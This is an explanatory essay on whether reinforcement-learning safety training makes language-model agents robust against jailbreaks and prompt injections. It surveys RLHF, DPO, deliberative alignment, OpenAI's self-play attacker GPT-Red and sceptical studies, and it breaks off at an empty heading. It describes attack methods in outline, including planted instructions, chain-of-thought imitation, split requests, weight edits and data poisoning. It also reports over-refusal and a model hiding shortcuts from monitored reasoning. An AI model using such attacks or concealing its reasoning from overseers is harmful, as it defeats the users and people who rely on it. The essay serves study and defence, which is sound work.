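# Does reinforcement learning from feedback make language-model agents safer against adversarial users?

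## How models are trained to refuse, and who attacks them as agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents. Some of those documents explain how to do harm, and a model fresh from pretraining will continue them as readily as any others. Companies that offer these models to the public therefore train them further, partly to teach them which requests to decline and which actions to avoid. This safety training mainly uses reinforcement learning from feedback, which raises the probability of outputs scored highly by people, by a model trained on people's judgements, or by an AI grader.

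The same companies now deploy their models as agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions, such as opening a web page, editing a file or sending a message. Some people attack these agents to get help that the model would normally refuse, and others to turn the agent against its own user. Anyone who relies on safety training to stop them assumes that safety training on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) yields an agent that stays safe when attacked. Researchers disagree about this. Some think the training makes agents robust, some think it removes only the failures that came up in training, and others think refusal is one safeguard among several and shouldn't be expected to stop every attack on its own.

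### From predicting text to following instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to follow instructions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations of how a good assistant would answer a range of prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.

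Choosing between answers is quicker than writing them, so the next stage used comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers, between four and nine at a time. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The training fits those numbers to the contractors' choices by a simple rule. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

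P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%.

Reinforcement learning came last. On about 31,000 further prompts, this time without human labels, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form of the goal, which is to maximise

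E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt from the training set, and y is a response that the model writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is its average over prompts and responses.
- π, "the policy", is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability.
- π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after learning from the demonstrations.
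- KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's responses, and it is zero when the two agree.
- β sets the price of moving away.

The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text somewhat like its training text. A policy whose outputs differ enough from that text will produce nonsense that scores well.

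The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues also give:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The optimal policy is the reference model with its responses reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, and a refusal scores 1 and compliance 0. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy still complies 5.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, it complies about 0.04% of the time, and no finite reward would bring that rate to zero.

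The larger issue for security is that the average E covers only prompts in the training set. The objective does not directly constrain the model's behaviour when x is unlike any of those prompts, and an attacker is free to write such an x. Refusal may well generalise beyond the training prompts, as many learned behaviours do, but how far it generalises is an empirical question.

### Where refusal came from

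InstructGPT, the resulting model, did not refuse much. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, let the model produce harmful output on request, and left refusal to later work. When a prompt instructed it to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic published a version that included refusal, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked crowdworkers to "red-team" a model, which meant looking for its failures by trying to talk it into toxic language or into helping with something like a bank robbery. At each turn the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The first batch of data held 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 in which workers had picked the more helpful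 reply. A reward model trained on the mixture learned to prefer polite refusal of harmful requests, and reinforcement learning passed that preference on to the assistant. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team. Refusal training has therefore involved attackers from the beginning, though these were paid, fairly few, and working on a chatbot.

It also led to over-refusal, in which the model declines legitimate requests. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who voiced any displeasure. Bai and colleagues convincingly explain that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to earn an excellent harmlessness score, and the model only has to recognize a request as harmful to produce it. The workers had marked the worse of two replies, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not what a very good answer to a harmful request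 looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. But if refusal depends only on classifying requests, an attacker can get around it by getting a harmful request misclassified.

The same group tested how much optimisation a reward model can bear. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against one while scoring the results with the other. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then parted, with the model used in training giving the higher marks. Past that point the policy was learning, in part, to please one particular grader. (The KL penalty is meant to restrain this, yet the group set its weight at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.)

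### What later methods changed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without reinforcement learning, strictly speaking. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution, which gives the best policy in terms of the reward, and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward equals β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on preference pairs, as a classification problem, with no separate reward model and no fresh sampling during training.

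In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the crowdworkers who judged harm with AI feedback. They wrote around ten principles in plain language and had a model apply them. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and an assistant trained only to be helpful recommends a fictitious app. When prompted to criticise its answer, the model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted again, it rewrites its answer to advise against it. The researchers trained a model on many such revisions. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI compared pairs of responses using the principles, and the researchers trained the reward model on its choices for harmlessness and on human labels for helpfulness.

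Graders that consult written rules came with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The methods above use the rules only to produce labels, and the model has to infer the rules from examples. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the model instead learns the text of the safety policy and practises reasoning about it, and the grader that supplies its reward also has access to the policy.

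The reward has changed as well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. It scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for compliance with the safety policy, s, and sets the reward to h · s. A response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45, while a refusal that points the user to something useful might score 0.6 and 1, and get 0.6. A severe violation gets zero however helpful it is. This trains the model to give "safe completions", which provide whatever help is harmless and withhold the rest.

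To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and ran both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model did better than the other on dual-use prompts, which have both innocent and harmful readings, and about as well on openly malicious ones. OpenAI built the method into GPT-5. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the rate of safe completions as a primary measure and applied it to the model's actions as well as its replies.

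### From answering to acting

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system in which a language model plans, calls tools, acts on an outside environment, and adapts to the results. It divides the agent's work into eight stages: parsing the request, retrieving relevant information, reasoning about it, planning, selecting an action, executing it, observing the result, and reviewing its own output. The agent then repeats the cycle. Simple agents skip some stages, while others repeat the middle ones dozens of times within one task.

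When the wifi request is made in a chat, everything relevant fits in one sentence, any harm would lie in the text of the reply, and a refusal ends the matter. An agent with a command line on the user's laptop can also decline before it does anything if the user asks outright for a break-in. But the user might say only that the laptop must be online in ten minutes. The agent finds that the user's router is down, searches the web for help, and lists the networks in range, including the neighbour's password-protected one. Breaking into that network is now one possible next command among several, although nobody asked for it, and it may appear thousands of words into a record that consists mostly of tool output. If the agent does break in, writing afterwards about respecting other people's networks does not undo the harm.

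In the original training, Ouyang and colleagues used an environment that presented a prompt, took one response, scored it and stopped. An agent's context is much longer, and harm can come from a series of steps that each look ordinary. Strangers also wrote much of what the agent reads, such as web pages, emails and files. This material reaches the model in the same stream as the user's instructions, and the model has to determine which text has authority.

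Developers have since extended the training to cover some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a model that learned to follow policies on when to ask the user for confirmation before a risky action. Anthropic tests its models for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, where the attacker is the user, and separately for resistance to planted instructions, where the attacker is a third party.

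### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a user help the model was trained to refuse. A "universal" jailbreak works across many different requests. Developers also rank instructions by source. Instructions from the company that built the product rank above the user's, and text that the agent merely comes across should have no authority. A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides a higher-ranking one. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, as when a customer persuades a shop's AI assistant to ignore the shop's rules. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in content that the agent reads.

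The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection. To resist a jailbreak, the model has to recognise that a request is harmful. A planted instruction may be innocent in itself, such as to forward a document, and wrong to follow only because of who issued it. A model could therefore be excellent at refusing dangerous requests and still follow instructions that a stranger planted on a web page.

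Shahriar and colleagues found that about half of the attacks on agents in the literature exist only because the target is an agent. About two in five are attacks on plain language models that either carry over unchanged or become more severe when the model has tools and memory.

### Six threat models

Whether an agent "stays safe when attacked" depends on the attacker. Security researchers describe the attacker with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they control, what they know, how often they may try and what they want. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and watch outputs, a grey-box attacker also knows some details, such as the developer's hidden instructions or the list of tools, and a white-box attacker has the model's parameters. Most of the attacks that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed succeed with black-box access.

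Six threat models cover most of the dispute over safety training.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | The wifi request in this attacker's hands |
|---|---|---|
| A user who asks outright | The wording of one request | Asks the agent to break into the neighbour's network |
| A user who adapts and retries | Every user message, and the number of attempts | Changes the request after each refusal until a version gets through |
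| A third party who plants instructions | Some of the content the agent reads, but none of the user's messages | Leaves text on a help page that redirects the agent while it looks for a fix |
| A user who hides or divides the purpose | The stated reason, and how the task is split across requests, sessions or models | Poses as the network's owner, or asks for harmless-looking parts one at a time |
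| Someone who can alter the weights | The model's parameters, and through them all of its behaviour | Takes an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, and trains the refusals away |
| Someone who can corrupt training data | Some of the documents, demonstrations or comparisons that the model learns from | Inserts examples that switch refusal off in circumstances of the attacker's choosing |

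These attackers act on different parts of the objective given earlier. Users and third parties can choose only x, the text that reaches the model. Developers can at least try to prepare the policy for such text with reinforcement learning, including adversarial training, which uses attacks made to defeat the model. Someone who holds the weights can edit π directly after the developer's training is over. Someone who corrupts the data acts before or during training, on the comparisons behind r or on the documents and demonstrations behind π_ref. More of the usual refusal training would not obviously address either of the last two attackers.

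Users with a hidden purpose are hard to handle because their text may contain no sign of harm. Yuan and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's o3, a model with conventional refusal training. It fully answered a technical question but refused a second version that asked for the same information and sounded more sinister. Judging the output instead of the user's apparent intent helps here, since the information is equally dangerous either way. It helps less when each output is harmless on its own and the harm comes from combining them.

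### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which depends on how attacks are counted. For prompt injections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defending model, which gives a rate per attempt. For jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI's Astra card reports the defender's success under a budget of n attempts, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

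The two kinds of figure can differ greatly for the same model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same prompt again may help little, but an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack based on the model's responses, may gain a lot.

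A success rate also depends on whether the model is tested with its surrounding safeguards. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and offline detection of misuse, but its jailbreak tests measure the model without the production safeguards. The source of the attacks matters too, because resisting attackers used in training is only weak evidence that a model will resist others. In Astra's tests on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, half the prompts came from a held-out attacker, whose attacks OpenAI had not used in training.

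Jailbreaking an agent helps the attacker only if the agent then completes the harmful task. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. To score highly, an agent must competently carry out a task's several steps after the attack. Simple jailbreak templates adapted from chatbots were enough to make agents do this. The leading models of the time were also "surprisingly compliant" without a jailbreak, so the weakest attacker in the table, a user who simply asks, often succeeded. Two years later, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra recognises harm in agentic requests and avoids harmful actions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use.

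## The case that reinforcement learning makes agents robust

The objective in reinforcement learning covers only the prompts in the training set, which may not include those an attacker would write. To fill this gap, OpenAI has one model search for such prompts and trains another model on what the first one finds. On this view, an agent that fails against an attack has had too little of this training, or training on too narrow a range of attacks, and its developer can correct this with more training on more kinds of attack. OpenAI claims that the training already makes models much more robust, including against attacks they were not trained on, and that larger training runs will make them more so. Still, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red*, the main technical account of the method, that robustness "remains far from solved", and OpenAI continues to surround its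 models with classifiers and monitoring.

### Reasoning about written rules

An early step was deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in December 2024. They started with a reasoning model that had no safety training, gave it prompts along with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and had it write out its reasoning and then an answer. A grader that could also read the policy scored the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so it had to learn the policy's content. After that, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that could read the policy to score its answers. They hid the chain of thought from this grader because rewarding the reasoning might teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

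The method is meant to help with disguised requests, which can slip past a model that only sorts requests into harmful and harmless. A model that reasons first has a chance to work out what the user really wants and check it against a rule. Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason in this way, and that the method also reduced over-refusal. The reduction matters because a developer can easily increase resistance by making a model refuse more of everything. When the researchers left encoded and non-English prompts out of the safety training, the model still coped well with both kinds of jailbreak, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of bad prompts.

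Nearly two years later, in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI still credits reasoning with helping its models follow its policies and "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules". But Wallace and colleagues cite deliberative alignment as an example of training on a limited stock of attacks from human testers, prompted models or real incidents. They write that models quickly overfit to the patterns in these attacks and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. One of their tests used a class of attacks that exploit a model's reasoning by imitating its chain of thought. GPT-5.1, a reasoning model with substantial robustness training, withstood only 5.2% of them.

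### Training against the worst attack

The usual objective rewards good behaviour on average over the training prompts. Adversarial training aims at the worst case instead. Its ideal form is a min-max problem:

min over θ of E_t [ max over a in A(t) of H(θ, t, a) ]

- θ stands for the parameters of the defending model.
- t is a task, such as summarising an inbox, and E_t is the average over tasks.
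- A(t) is the set of attacks that the threat model allows on that task.
- H(θ, t, a) is the harm that results when the model works on task t under attack a. In the simplest case it is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

For any given parameters, the attacker picks the most damaging attack available, and the developer picks the parameters for which that attack does the least harm.

Suppose 99% of the attacks in a training set use a common trick and 1% use a rare one. A model that falls for the common trick 1% of the time and the rare trick 60% of the time has an average failure rate of about 1.6%. A model that falls for each trick 3% of the time has a higher average failure rate, but it is far safer against an attacker who can choose between them, because that attacker will use whichever trick works best.

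Researchers first developed adversarial training for small image classifiers, where the inner problem is fairly tractable because pixel values vary continuously and researchers can use calculus to find which way to change them. Text is discrete, and an attack on an agent may take effect only after many steps, so developers can only approximate the inner maximum for a language-model agent. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), it is common practice in industry and research to run an automated attacker against a base model, collect the prompt injections that work, and train the model to ignore them and complete the user's task. Developers often build the attacker with reinforcement learning, because one trained attacker can write injections for many tasks, so developers don't have to optimise a new string for each.

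Replacing the maximum with a trained attacker turns the problem into a game between two policies. The defender's training lowers the expected harm and the attacker's training raises it. If the game reached an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy, no other attacker under the same threat model could do better on average than the trained one. A success rate of 0.05% would then be an upper bound on the average success rate of any such attacker. In practice, nobody can verify that training has reached an equilibrium. The trained attacker finds some attacks and misses others, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case. Any model looks robust against a weak attacker, which is a good reason to devote substantial resources to training a strong one.

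### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 and keeps for internal use. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and a collection of defenders learn at the same time, each from the other's latest behaviour. The researchers built most of the training environments from tasks they already used to train capable agents, such as browsing, reading email, calling a developer's functions or working on code, and let GPT-Red alter part of what the defender reads.

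Each environment has its own threat model. GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a small set of unprivileged files. For example, it could rewrite the body of an email, but not the workings of the email tool or the file that holds a user's standing instructions for the agent. Its input typically includes the user's latest message and the original content at the point of attack, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text. Few outsiders would have that much information about a commercial product, so in this respect the exercise is harder for the defender than real use.

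One round of self-play runs as follows.

1. The training system draws a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as leaking a secret or deleting files.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks, some in ordinary code and some by language models, test whether the submission respects the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
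5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
6. Graders score both sides, and reinforcement learning updates both.

The rewards differ by type of attack. For an indirect injection, GPT-Red earns its reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal, while the defender must both ignore the planted instruction and solve the original task. A defender that abandons the task whenever it suspects an attack therefore scores badly, even if it stops the attack. For direct injections, code can often determine whether the attack succeeded, for instance by checking whether the defender revealed a PIN it was told to keep secret. For jailbreaks, a grader uses a rubric to measure how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe completion. The researchers discard jailbreaks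 that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation of it, since these give the user nothing new.

Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker succeeded considerably more often when it could revise its attempts. They gave an attacker with no special training a fixed number of queries, which it could spend either on independent attempts or on successive ones, seeing the result of each before writing the next. The advantage of successive attempts grew with the number of queries.

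Getting varied attacks was harder, because attackers trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow kind. The researchers therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that GPT-Red had to look for each one's weakness. When an early version trained against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others.

They also tested whether training the attacker helped. In a controlled experiment on direct injections, they trained a smaller GPT-5 model against each of three attackers: an ordinary model prompted to attack, the same model with the ability to query the defender, and a model trained through self-play. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. This is better evidence for the method than any comparison between OpenAI's products, which differ in many ways besides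 their safety training. Later versions of the attacker were also stronger against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so training had not just adapted the attacker to its latest opponent.

The full run used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

### What GPT-Red could break

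OpenAI tested GPT-Red outside its training by recreating the scenarios of a 2025 competition in which people tried to hijack agents by planting instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this gap comes from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5, with no training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without querying the defender. It did much better when it could query, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, who may find kinds of attack it would not consider.

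GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent on ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data. GPT-5.5, using the same tools, did as well on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. GPT-Red successfully attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, too.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write injections for GPT-5.6's training and mixed them in with the model's other tasks. It had been training models on attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red since about GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.1 is the natural point of comparison.

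The clearest gain was against the attacks that imitate a model's chain of thought, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family. Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. On the hardest benchmark of direct injections, it fails a sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model of four months earlier. OpenAI also checked whether Sol achieved these results by refusing more or doing less. It found general capabilities unaffected and concludes that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

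Indirect injections are harder to stop, and the results depend on how much the test differs from training. Wallace and colleagues repeated the competition exercise with GPT-Red attacking each recent model. Its success rate, averaged over attempts, fell steadily to below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the original human attacks from the competition, though people had written those against older models.

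The most demanding tests used attacks and settings that the researchers had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. They sorted a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger. They also held back one set of tasks from each domain, such as web search, and one entire domain, agentic coding. GPT-5.6 withstood between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, so what it learned clearly carries over to stronger attacks and new kinds of work. But on the set where it did worst, close to half of the attacks succeeded, far more than 0.05%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out the same contrast in OpenAI's published results, where attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed into the chat.

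Robustness to jailbreaks improved less. In August 2026 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT and tested it, at its lowest reasoning setting, against attackers who adapt over several turns. The accompanying card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that the model performed "comparably to recent predecessors" and calls results from this still-changing test "directional rather than definitive". Wallace and colleagues had already acknowledged that GPT-Red had been trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images than on other injections. They treat this as a gap in coverage that they plan to fill.

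### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI continued to scale up adversarial training with GPT-Red for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It reports that robustness per query to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which cut the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%, or to about an eighteenth. Astra reached 99.99% on direct injections, and OpenAI now considers that test saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress. The security company Gray Swan also found Astra harder to hijack than Sol in outside tests.

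In October OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. 鲍 reports their scores in the Chinese news article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The table converts these scores to failure rates.

| Model | Failures on indirect injections | Failures on direct injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 0.01% |
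| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 0.21% |

OpenAI used its GPT-Red method on the whole GPT-6 family, yet GPT-6 Sol fails on indirect injections about fourteen times as often as Astra, the flagship. The models that most ChatGPT users have lack most of Astra's gain over the previous generation. Astra's averages are therefore weak evidence of how robust an agent will be if it runs on a cheaper GPT-6 model.

Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model also resisted jailbreaks better, refusing 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fixed jailbreak sets in the Astra card favour newer models because their attacks were designed to beat earlier ones. OpenAI attributes the improvement to "new training techniques" that it does not describe, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from extra computation, better attackers or something else. OpenAI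 also has the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk. In OpenAI's general tests, however, Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests.

The multi-turn results matter more to the argument than the results on the fixed sets. Astra did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had held out of training and describes as "quite different" from the ones it trained on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also claims greater jailbreak resistance over longer sequences of messages and actions, which are normal for agents. According to 鲍, GPT-6 Sol and Luna also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts tested. A weakness that OpenAI's researchers had attributed in July to thin coverage had therefore shrunk by the autumn, much as they expected.

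GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, interrupted the run of improvements. In the system card overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI discloses that it found regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. SecureBio, an outside tester, saw something similar. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that, with the surrounding biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had refused such requests in the same condition. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations a week later. An updated variant then refused every such request, as variants with the full production safeguards had done throughout.

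The speed of the repair may not support the case for training, because SecureBio describes the variants it tested as sharing one underlying set of weights and differing in their safeguards. The repair therefore need not have involved any new reinforcement learning. The episode also shows that a new model is not automatically as robust as its predecessor. If robustness has to be re-established for each release, developers need to repeat both the training and the tests each time.

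### From these results to scaling

OpenAI concludes more broadly that robustness grows with the amount of computation a developer uses to improve it. It describes a "flywheel" in which today's attacker makes the next model more robust, which then forces the next attacker to improve. If that is right, safety can keep pace with capability, because each more capable model can also be used to build a more capable attacker. The developer would also have one advantage, since a company that trains frontier models can spend far more on finding attacks than most people who want to misuse those models.

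Several findings are consistent with this. In the controlled experiment, robustness rose more or less steadily over the course of self-play. GPT-Red found more attacks when it was allowed more queries, and successive products became harder to break as OpenAI put more computation into their attackers. But Wallace and colleagues claim only that robustness improves when training computation, the attacker's search at test time and the range of environments grow together. The product comparisons cannot show how much each of these contributed, or how much of the improvement came from general gains in capability. A developer who added only computation and kept training on the same few environments might see much less improvement.

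The inference also needs a premise about people, namely that trained attackers resemble real ones. A little algebra shows how much depends on it. Let p(a) be the probability that the trained attacker produces attack a, let q(a) be the probability that real attackers do, and let f(a) be the chance that the attack succeeds. Real attackers then succeed at the rate

Σ q(a) · f(a) ≤ M · Σ p(a) · f(a), where M is the largest value of q(a) / p(a)

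The sum on the right is the failure rate that the developer measures. If real attackers use some attack a hundred times as often as GPT-Red does, a measured rate of 0.05% guarantees only that they succeed at most 5% of the time. If they use an attack that GPT-Red never produces, M is infinite and the measured rate puts no limit on their success rate. The model may still resist that attack, because training generalises, but showing this requires evidence other than GPT-Red's success rate.

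Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red's attacks resemble human ones. GPT-Red did well in scenarios that other people had designed, with goals it had not trained on. In at least one case, it found the same kind of attack as human experts: independent researchers discovered attacks that imitate chain of thought at about the same time. GPT-5.6's success against the human attacks from the competition also suggests a resemblance, with the reservation about those attacks' age.

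However, attackers trained with reinforcement learning tend to repeat themselves. *PIPETTE* notes that recent methods try to counter this by regularising differences in surface text, but the attacker can still express the same idea in new words. OpenAI's use of many defenders encourages deeper variety because it rewards the attacker for finding a different weakness in each. Even so, self-play can only add variety within the set A(t) the developer has defined. In GPT-Red's environments for indirect injection, the attacker controls one tool result or a few files, so an attacker who could plant consistent false information in several places an agent consults would be outside that set.

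## The case that training only removes the failures it has seen

After training on attacks from GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 could withstand most attacks that imitate a model's chain of thought, which had almost always defeated GPT-5.1. OpenAI takes this as evidence that training produces robustness, but the result is also consistent with the sceptical view that each round of training removes only the failures someone has already found, leaving others for the next attacker to find. GPT-5.1 had also received substantial robustness training, which did little to protect it from a kind of attack that training had not covered.

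The argument has four premises:

1. Safety training uses a finite sample of requests and attacks.
2. It rewards good behaviour on average over that sample.
3. The attacker chooses an input after the training is over.
4. Some input outside the sample brings back behaviour that pretraining left in the model.

If all four are true, some attack will succeed. But that attack might be very hard to find, and training might still protect the model well beyond the attacks it was trained on. Training clearly does this to some extent, since deliberative alignment also helped against kinds of jailbreak that the researchers had left out of the training. The dispute is about whether the protection extends to every attack that an attacker could find.

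### A finite sample, scored on average

A failure can survive training if the prompts that trigger it are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails on a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million of the prompts a developer would collect. A training set of 100,000 prompts then has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. If one is included, it contributes one part in 100,000 to the average that training improves. But an attacker who learns of the weakness can send that kind of prompt every time.

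Training has far more attacks to cover when attackers combine techniques, since twenty known techniques give more than a million possible combinations. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested combined attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using 70 prompts in seven categories of harm. One technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and three together succeeded 71.4%. They conclude that the model had learned to resist the techniques separately but not in combination. The evidence is thin, because the two rates correspond to success in one category and in five, so the difference comes from only four categories, and one pair of techniques did as well as all three. Shida and colleagues also did not examine the model's training data, so they only inferred that it lacked these combinations.

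Developers can reply that they no longer have to collect the sample by hand. In self-play, an attacker such as GPT-Red keeps producing new attacks for as long as the developer pays for the computation, and it can combine techniques. A finite sample is also not necessarily a fatal problem. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the gap between a policy trained on n examples of feedback and the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the data halves the gap. But the proof requires "feature coverage", roughly that the data represent all the features on which good behaviour depends, and an attacker looks for the inputs where coverage fails.

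Adversarial training addresses the premise about averages directly, though only for attacks the developer's search finds. A reward also acts only on what the grader scores. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

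### An attacker who chooses last

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the sceptical case its standard form. The researchers tried 30 jailbreak methods on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red-teaming. The companies had used such examples in safety training, so the models should have been well prepared to refuse them. The researchers counted a request as answered if any of 28 attacks worked on it, to represent an attacker who picks the method to suit the request. By this measure, GPT-4 and Claude each answered all 32. On 317 further requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best methods worked on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

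Claude's results best illustrate the sceptics' argument. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack in the study, including some that worked on GPT-4. It even refused a harmless request in the same format. But it was no safer than GPT-4 against an attacker who could switch methods.

Those models are now more than three years old, and developers have since started testing models on attackers kept out of training, to measure the gap that Wei and colleagues exposed. GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks, but far from all, in tests that differed from its training, and GPT-6 Astra resisted unfamiliar attackers better than its predecessors did. A model that had only memorised past failures would presumably have done much worse. However, the developer also chooses the held-out attackers, which may share blind spots with those used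 in training.

### Two causes of failure

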